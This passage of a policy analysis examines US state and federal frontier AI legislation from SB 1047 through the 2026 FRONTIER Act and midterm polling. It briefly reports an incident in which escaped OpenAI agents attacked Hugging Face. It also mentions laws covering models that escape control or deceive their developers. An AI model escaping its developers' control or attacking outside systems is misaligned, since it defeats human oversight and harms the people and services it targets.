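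Nuclear testing offers a precedent for starting with the powerful states. In 1963, after years of wider talks had failed, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in less than two weeks to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. More than a hundred countries later joined the treaty. Protests about radioactive fallout, some from governments without nuclear weapons, had helped push the three powers towards it. France refused to join and went on testing in the Pacific. Australia and New Zealand sued it at the International Court of Justice in 1973, and in 1974 France announced that it would move its tests underground. So two middle powers helped change a nuclear state's behaviour though it had not signed the treaty. But they could sue because France had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, which neither the United States nor China does today.

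## Why have some American states passed frontier AI laws?

American states cannot sign treaties, but they can regulate companies that do business within their borders, including the frontier developers that a treaty among middle powers would struggle to reach. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating these developers, but most state AI bills fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills of every kind introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

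### Two bills from one senator

California provides the best comparison of a failed bill with a successful one. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the duties SB 1047 would have imposed. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. The developer would also have had to assess the model before release and withhold it if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and data-centre operators would have had to find out whether customers planned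 to train a covered model.

Under the bill, a developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost of training, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offence. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

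Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) reports that the state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. Its supporters included the Center for AI Safety and Elon Musk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Anthropic offered cautious support after Wiener accepted some of its suggested changes. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill, according to CalMatters (2024). Prominent Democrats also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor, according to Fortune (2024). These Democrats' opposition made it easier for a Democratic governor to veto the bill.

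Business groups objected most to liability. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) compared a model's developer to an engine maker held responsible for every dangerous vehicle that others build with its engines. A customer might, for example, retrain a model on weapons data the developer had never used. The comparison overstates the duty, because the bill required only reasonable care. But developers had grounds to worry, because nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable when the harm in question had never occurred.

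Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but remained open to regulation. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. On the same day he announced that experts would help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li was one of the three leaders of the resulting working group, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. The report took no position on any bill, but Wiener could now present SB 53 as a way to carry out the advice of the governor's own experts, including Li, who had opposed SB 1047.

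### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) also requires a report with each new model. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. SB 53 does not require a shutdown mechanism or prohibit the release of a dangerous model. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that it also does not make developers liable for what others do with their models.

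Wiener did add some duties in SB 53. It counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, which SB 1047 did not. Large developers must also summarize any assessments of the risks from their internal use of models and send the summaries to the state, normally every three months. This requirement matters to campaigners who worry about what happens in a laboratory before a model is released.

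Shortly before the final vote, Wiener made further concessions to the bill's opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists them, including these:

- He dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030.
- He raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- He cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.
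- He removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside testers do not have them.
- He narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

Because of the last change, a loss of control now counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Few people discussed this consequence at the time. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so California probably could not have demanded a report under that heading. Another heading, which covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk, might have applied.

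The Chamber of Commerce insisted in 2024 that no amendment could fix SB 1047. In 2025 it opposed SB 53 only "unless amended" and thanked Wiener for his changes. It still wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations without penalty, and it complained that the bill left out small developers with dangerous models.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest models. Yet he later signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and limits its main duties to companies with high revenue. His working group had warned against thresholds based on a company's size, and business groups quoted that warning to legislators. If narrow coverage had been his main objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. The two decisions fit better with his other objection, that SB 1047 set "stringent standards" for large models regardless of how they were used.

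### Why one pair cannot settle the cause

The two bills had the same sponsor, state and governor, but the duties, liability, company support, expert backing and federal politics all changed between 2024 and 2025. Any one of these changes could have been decisive in producing the different results, and two bills are too few to tell which mattered.

The changes also depended on one another. The weaker duties helped win company support, since Anthropic told legislators that it backed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure instead of prescriptive technical mandates. The expert report existed only because Newsom had vetoed the first bill. By 2025 several companies had also published their own safety frameworks, so Senator Scott Wiener's office could describe SB 53 as a way to hold everyone to promises that the leading companies had already made.

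Federal politics also changed. In 2024, opponents could tell legislators to wait for guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, and Newsom cited its work in his veto message. By September 2025, the Trump administration had turned against AI regulation, and the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. California could no longer expect much federal regulation but was still free to pass its own. We don't know whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 in 2024 or SB 1047 in 2025, because he never had the chance.

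### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's RAISE Act shows how a governor can weaken a bill without vetoing it. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts as SB 1047 at its minimum threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to pass amendments the following year. Such agreements are common in New York and let a governor bargain over the text of a bill that has already passed.

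The amendments brought the New York law close to California's. It now covers the same models and developers, and Hochul's office put the maximum penalties at $1 million and $3 million. The final text lacks whistleblower protections, which CSIS considers a missed opportunity because they would burden companies little. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, stricter than California's 15 days.

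Illinois then went further than California and New York. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, follows their laws but adds annual independent audits, stronger internal whistleblower channels and a ban on local AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors will check whether developers comply with the law. Latham & Watkins (2026) found no equivalent audit requirement in the other two states. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

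Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed a similar law but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Daily Herald). Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Developers would find it hard to leave all three, so the states' rules could work as a national standard.

California returned to audits in 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct. The original SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. These versions would have made audits more trustworthy without requiring any developer to commission one. Companies have less reason to fight such laws than to fight the audit requirement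 Wiener had dropped from SB 53.

Connecticut legislators passed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026. CCIA, a trade group, opposed it at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto in May, warning that it would fragment regulation. He signed it anyway, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lamont had been sceptical of earlier AI bills, and his opposition helped stop one in 2024. His signature shows that a trade group's objection does not always stop a bill, but the group may still have got some of what it wanted if legislators softened the bill before it reached him.

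### Colorado's win did not last

Colorado acted before any of these states. In May 2024 it passed an AI Act that required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination when they developed or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. They then replaced the act in May 2026 (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, *Between Niti and Nyaya*, 2026), so the original duties never applied.

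Advocates in Colorado won at the first three of the six stages but lost before the act took effect. The act was vulnerable partly because it would have given new duties to so many organisations, including employers, banks, insurers and hospitals. All of them had a reason to ask for changes during the two years before it began. SB 53 gives a similar reason to only a handful of very large companies.

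| Law or bill | Coverage | Main duty | Supporters | Opponents | Outcome | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Prevent critical harm, keep a shutdown mechanism, undergo audits | Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk; Anthropic cautiously | OpenAI, Meta, Google, business groups, Nancy Pelosi | Vetoed September 2024 | None |
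| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | AI safety, labour and child-safety groups; Anthropic | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group; others unless amended | Signed September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 after amendment | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | AI safety groups; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | Technology trade groups | Signed December 2025, then amended | 1 January 2027 |
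| Illinois SB 315 | Similar thresholds to SB 53 | Duties like SB 53's, plus annual independent audits | Governor Pritzker, legislators from both parties | Trump administration, which opposes state frontier laws generally | Signed July 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act | Developers and users of AI for important decisions | Take reasonable care against discrimination | Consumer and civil-rights groups | Technology and business groups | Signed May 2024, replaced May 2026 | Never applied |

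SB 53 took effect in January 2026, though CSIS gives its start date as January 2027. State agencies must start publishing annual reports in January 2027 on the incidents and whistleblower complaints they receive.

### How AI becomes a partisan issue

The fate of these laws also depends on whether AI becomes another dispute between Republicans and Democrats. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied this question for *How New Issues Become Polarized* before ChatGPT made AI prominent. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also examined votes, hearings and floor debates on laws that three states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

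In the survey, about 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats. The parties disagreed more about methods. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight.

Similar divisions appeared in the case studies:

- **Idaho, 2019.** A bill on software that assesses defendants before trial originally required proof that the software was free from bias. After opponents disputed the problem, its Republican sponsor settled for public access to the data and documents. The legislature passed it unanimously.
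- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** A law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI analysed their video interviews won support from both parties. Two years later some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.
- **Colorado, 2021.** A law against discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations opposed the bill or asked for large changes, twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it, and no academics testified.
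- **Colorado, 2022.** A law restricting facial recognition in schools and policing won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that sponsors kept bipartisan support through "subsystem shopping", or choosing the policy area in which legislators discussed a bill. Idaho's sponsor, for example, presented his bill as a question about secret technology and played down criminal justice. He also had help from the bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business if courts used the software to release more defendants. Companies can therefore be useful allies when a technology threatens their business.

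The researchers warn that this agreement can be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a weak law as a first step, while Republicans accept it to prevent a stronger one. The two sides quarrel when someone proposes the next step.

The study has clear limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Only about 2% of the legislators responded, an average of three per state and none from California. The case studies cover only enacted laws, so they cannot show which disputes killed a bill. The sample contained about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a difference between the parties of less than roughly 17 percentage points would often fail to reach statistical significance. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the parties agreed.

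The findings fit Colorado's AI Act well, since it concerned discrimination and burdened many established businesses. They fit frontier laws less well. SB 53 first passed the California Senate by 37 votes to none. The final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), even though Wiener had weakened the bill in between. Illinois passed its stricter law with support from both parties, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Neither party is yet closely identified with the issue of catastrophic risk, and that may have mattered more in Illinois than the strictness of the law's duties.

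### Did advocates learn, or ask for less?

One explanation for these laws is that advocates learned from the defeat of SB 1047. They obtained an expert report, built on promises companies had already made and assembled a broad coalition. More than 50 organisations registered support for SB 53, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the University of California. CSIS adds that legislators in different states coordinated with each other, and many of the same civil-society groups were active in several states and in Europe.

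It is less clear that the coalition made the difference, because the list of supporters changed less between SB 1047 and SB 53 than the official expert advice did. SB 1047 already had supporters outside the AI safety movement, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. One of its co-sponsors, Economic Security California Action, also co-sponsored SB 53.

The other explanation is that the new bills passed because they required less. SB 53 left out liability, compulsory shutdown and customer checks, three of the provisions that business groups had attacked most. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to weaken its requirements. But weaker bills can still fail. Wiener had softened SB 1047 before the veto, and Utah's HB 286, a Republican transparency bill, failed in 2026 after the White House opposed it.

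Illinois's law is evidence that states sometimes require more of leading AI companies than those companies already do. Illinois legislators asked for more than California's did and still passed their law. It requires annual independent audits of a kind that developers had not been paying for, and legislators had seen the same requirement fail in two other states.

A narrower version of the "asked for less" explanation is still plausible. The Illinois law contains none of SB 1047's most contested powers, and its auditors check whether developers comply with the law, much of which concerns frameworks that developers write themselves. None of the three states' laws imposes broad liability or lets officials stop a model's release. The maximum Illinois fine for a first violation is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer that must hire an auditor.

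The learning explanation also fits Illinois, but in a different way from California. Once two large states had similar laws, an Illinois legislator could propose one extra duty without defending an entirely new system. Developers were already preparing frameworks for California, so an audit added less to their costs than it would have in 2024. But the text does not show whether advocates persuaded legislators to keep the audit or legislators wanted it anyway.

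Illinois also differs from California in ways that have little to do with advocacy. Newsom's veto message began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Illinois had far fewer frontier developers to lose. Timing may also have helped. Illinois legislators voted in May 2026, a month after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. The Hugging Face attack came days after Pritzker signed the bill, so it could not have influenced the vote.

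The first two laws are better explained by advocates asking for less, because both governors approved a text only after its heaviest duties had been removed. Advocates may be able to win back one of those duties once another state has a modest law, as they did with compulsory audits in Illinois. Michigan's HB 4668 also contains compulsory audits and could be another test, though CSIS thinks legislators may remove them. The Illinois audits do not begin until January 2028, so opponents have 18 months from the signing to seek changes. Colorado's legislators replaced their law during a similar delay.

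## Has the US federal government closed the window or opened it?

Congress could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single statute. By early December 2026 it had neither done so nor passed its own frontier AI law. Presidents have made most federal policy on advanced AI, through measures that their successors can cancel.

### A duty that lasted less than fifteen months

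In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary promises at President Biden's White House, with no penalty for breaking them. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, protect unreleased models against theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies made the same promises in September.

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 mostly instructed federal agencies, but one section placed a legal duty on a few developers. That section relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly, but did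 not finish it before Biden left office.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending a duty that had already entered into force. Biden had no realistic alternative to an executive order, because Congress was not close to passing an AI law. Some of the work outlasted the order. The US AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and state legislators adopted the 10²⁶ threshold.

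### Attempts to stop the states

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans tied the ban to broadband money. A compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations, withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had supported the ban, including Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it once they knew they would lose. Supporters tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again.

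Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order, unlike a federal statute, cannot displace a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

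In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. By late November no court had settled the question.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and the state's legislature replaced it with a weaker one before a court ruled. Governor Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but the legislature had already postponed the act four months before Trump's order.

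The White House also intervened against a bill from its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and former Google sales employee, proposed HB 286, which would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required developers of popular chatbots that children might use to have a child protection plan. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

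Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the Senate, whereas Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, writes that Fiefia withdrew it. Both could be true if he withdrew it because senators would not pass it, and in either case it did not become law. The bill's failure did not stop Fiefia from beating a sitting senator in a Republican primary in June, by 69.5% to 30.5%, though nobody has shown that AI decided the race.

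In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reports, but Congress did not pass one. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois approved its stricter law the following July. Federal pressure coincided with a retreat in Utah, which Republicans run, and in Colorado, whose governor already had doubts about the law. It did not stop New York or Illinois, both large states with Democratic governors who wanted to sign.

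### The case for one national standard

A developer trains a frontier model once and offers it in every state. If California regulates the training, its legislators set policy for people in Ohio who cannot vote them out. A catastrophe would also cross state borders. The federal government employs weapons scientists and intelligence analysts who can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and no state has comparable expertise. Only the federal government can negotiate with China. So even someone who wants strict rules on catastrophic risk has good reasons to want Congress to write them.

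Companies add that state laws can contradict each other. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA gave the example of laws that require online services to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. States may also define an AI product differently. Schruers said smaller businesses would bear particularly heavy costs, and some services might withdraw from difficult states. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he assumes would follow, so the estimate is weak evidence that preemption would save money.

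Opponents of preemption answer that the conflicting rules have not appeared. More than 130 civil society groups told congressional leaders that states had intentionally harmonised the few regulatory bills they had passed, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. This is largely true of frontier laws, since New York and Illinois copied much of California's. The differences are growing, but a developer that can pass an Illinois audit and meet New York's 72-hour deadline will have little trouble complying with California's law.

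Schruers's example comes from another area of law, online safety, where state rules do differ and affect many small firms. The main federal bill on frontier AI would leave state protections for minors alone, so companies would still face the conflict over age checks even if Congress passed the bill in full.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Butler said a federal law could provide consistency if Congress matched the strongest state protections, with courts resolving direct conflicts as usual. Schruers said preemption was not an objective "for its own sake". Much of the remaining disagreement is about what Congress would require in return for displacing state law, and whether it would update those requirements in time. Fiefia objected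 to a proposed three-year freeze on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### What the events of 2026 produced

The attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026 looked like a focusing event. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said in a release from Trahan's office that an AI system had escaped "just this week" and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

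However, work on the FRONTIER Act began before the breach. Obernolte and Trahan had published a 269-page draft seven weeks earlier, and Houchin was already among its backers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The breach gave her a better argument for her position and, as with Kefauver's drug bill in 1962, the event helped people who already had a text ready.

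Public alarm grew in September. An Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. Two days later Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). His suspicion of their motives is reasonable, because established companies sometimes welcome rules that burden their rivals more. That would be a reason to write the rules carefully, but it is little evidence about whether the danger is real.

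More proposals followed the breach, and they differ widely in what they would do.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits and incident reports; allow emergency orders to stop a model | Introduced 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require developers to keep a way of shutting systems down | Introduced 23 July |
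| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced development until an agency exists | Introduced in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Have federal scientists write standards for controlling AI agents | Announced 9 September |
| Senate draft | John Thune (R), Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Create a duty of care; let the government block releases; override state laws | No text by mid-September |

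The Senate draft mattered most, because Thune was majority leader and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. Its duty of care would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Companies could go to federal court if the government blocked a model. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the main dispute is over who would run the safety tests. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

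The House also had little time to act. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that AI legislation could not be rushed, and the House had one working week left before it broke for the midterm elections. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced, though the bill went from five co-sponsors in July to eleven by mid-November.

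On 29 September Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Five of the six companies had made the 2023 promises to Biden, and the federal government, after revoking a binding duty, was again relying on voluntary commitments. The accord does go further in one respect by including an external auditor, as legislators had removed compulsory outside audits from the bills in California and New York. A later Congress could turn the promise into law, but members who dislike regulation can also cite the accord as a reason to wait.

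By early December the events had encouraged several bills, but none of the frontier bills had passed either chamber. Congress moved faster on electricity costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that includes protections for customers whose electricity costs may rise because of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

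It is too early to call the Hugging Face breach a failed focusing event, since the oil-spill law came nearly 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Still, legislation was harder to pass in 2026 than in 1962. The breach injured nobody, and sponsors offered competing remedies instead of improving one bill. Unlike Kennedy, Trump dismissed the danger. His opposition was probably the largest obstacle, since he could veto any bill.

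### How the FRONTIER Act changed

Obernolte and Trahan released their first version, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. An explanatory document from Trahan's office said the draft would override California's law on disclosing training data. It described the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", which in practice meant federal duties would replace them and state attorneys general would help enforce those duties.

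The line between development and use is hard to draw. A state might require chatbots to respond safely when a child mentions suicide. If a company complied by changing how it trains the model, its lawyers could argue that the rule regulated development. On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the clause, warning that companies would use it to challenge state measures in court. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that they included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans.

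Trahan also faced pressure from her own side. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts, and its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, said that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The service workers' union SEIU signed the 130 groups' letter against preemption, whereas organised labour did not join the later letter on safety standards. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

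The FRONTIER Act of 23 July took the frontier rules out of the larger draft and narrowed the preemption. It covers only developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate companies that use AI and protect minors. But the three barred areas are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and of Fiefia's bill in Utah.

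In return, the federal government would gain a power that no state law on frontier AI contains. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the safeguards described in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the developer could ask for a rapid hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. Because the power covers internal use, it would reach models that a company never sells, which rules based on market access tend to miss. But an administration that considers the risk a hoax might never use the power.

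On 19 November, sixteen days after the midterms, Trahan published an outline that replaces the ban on state rules with floor preemption, which would displace only weaker state laws. If Congress required companies to report incidents within seven days, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, but the federal deadline would replace California's usual 15 days. The comparison would be less clear if a state required faster reports but on fewer kinds of incident, because a court or agency would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall. Companies would still have to follow several sets of rules.

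Trahan's plans include broader incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. By late November she had not released the full text.

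The dates offer some clue to why the clause changed. Its opponents had been campaigning since before the June draft came out, but the July bill, though narrower, still contained a ban. Trahan offered the floor only after her party had won the House and she no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill there. The campaign had made the floor an obvious demand by then, but the election is probably what allowed her to offer it. Advocates now have much of what they wanted in the outline of a bill, but the bill lost its most important Republican supporter as a result.

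### What voters said about AI

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI policy, citing an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

Other surveys suggest the subject mattered little to voters. At a webinar a week after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan of Cygnal said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares several surveys that asked about the subject in different ways. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) adds an NBC poll from October.

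| Survey | What it asked, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much did AI and data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| AP Voter Poll | How much did AI data centres matter to your vote? | About one in four said crucial |
| TrueDot, half the sample | How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence you? | 57% a lot or some |
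| TrueDot, the other half | Did those positions influence you at all? If so, how much? | 33% said they did |
| TrueDot, most important issue | Which issue mattered most to your vote? | 3% chose data centres |
| NBC poll, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Cygnal | What drove your vote? | 1% AI |

TrueDot's experiment is the most informative because it randomly divided its respondents and changed only the question's wording. That moved the result by 24 points. People asked "how much" often answer at least a little, but many say no if first given the chance. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an interest in a low number, but NBC's October poll also found 3%.

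The 56% in the NBC exit poll is also low compared with the other answers. Voters could rate any number of issues as important, and 90% chose government corruption, 89% the cost of living, and more than 70% each the war in Iran and immigration enforcement. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump. Even among people who voted for Democratic House candidates, fewer than three in ten said AI data centres were crucial, and about half trusted neither party to handle AI better, according to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*.

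Voters were much clearer about data centres near their homes. Lundry counted 47 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with about 73% of all votes. Mills, using Ballotpedia's count, gives 40 of 41. The restricting side averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centres, but only 51% on procedural rules that did not mention them. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split evenly over data centres in the country as a whole, but 65% opposed one in their own town.

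These votes are weak evidence of what voters think about frontier AI rules. In the TrueDot survey, the most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, at 23%, ahead of harm from AI at 15%. Someone may want to keep a data centre out of town and have no opinion on who should audit the models it runs. The NBC question asked about AI and data centres together, so we can't tell from its result whether voters were worried about losing control of AI or about their power bills.

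Some evidence suggests that the issue of data centres helped Democrats. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) presents an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and background. But people who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he praised them, and a single survey cannot rule that out. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, though it suggests that their Republican opponents had also turned against data centres.

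Politicians may treat the election as a mandate on frontier AI, though it was not one. Buchanan's firm also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents placed AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers. A member of Congress who supports strict rules can now cite poll numbers and has little reason to fear that voters will punish them for it.

### What divided government allows

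When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will be able to pass a bill in the House without Republican help. In the Senate they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. The FRONTIER Act and every other unfinished bill will lapse when the old Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

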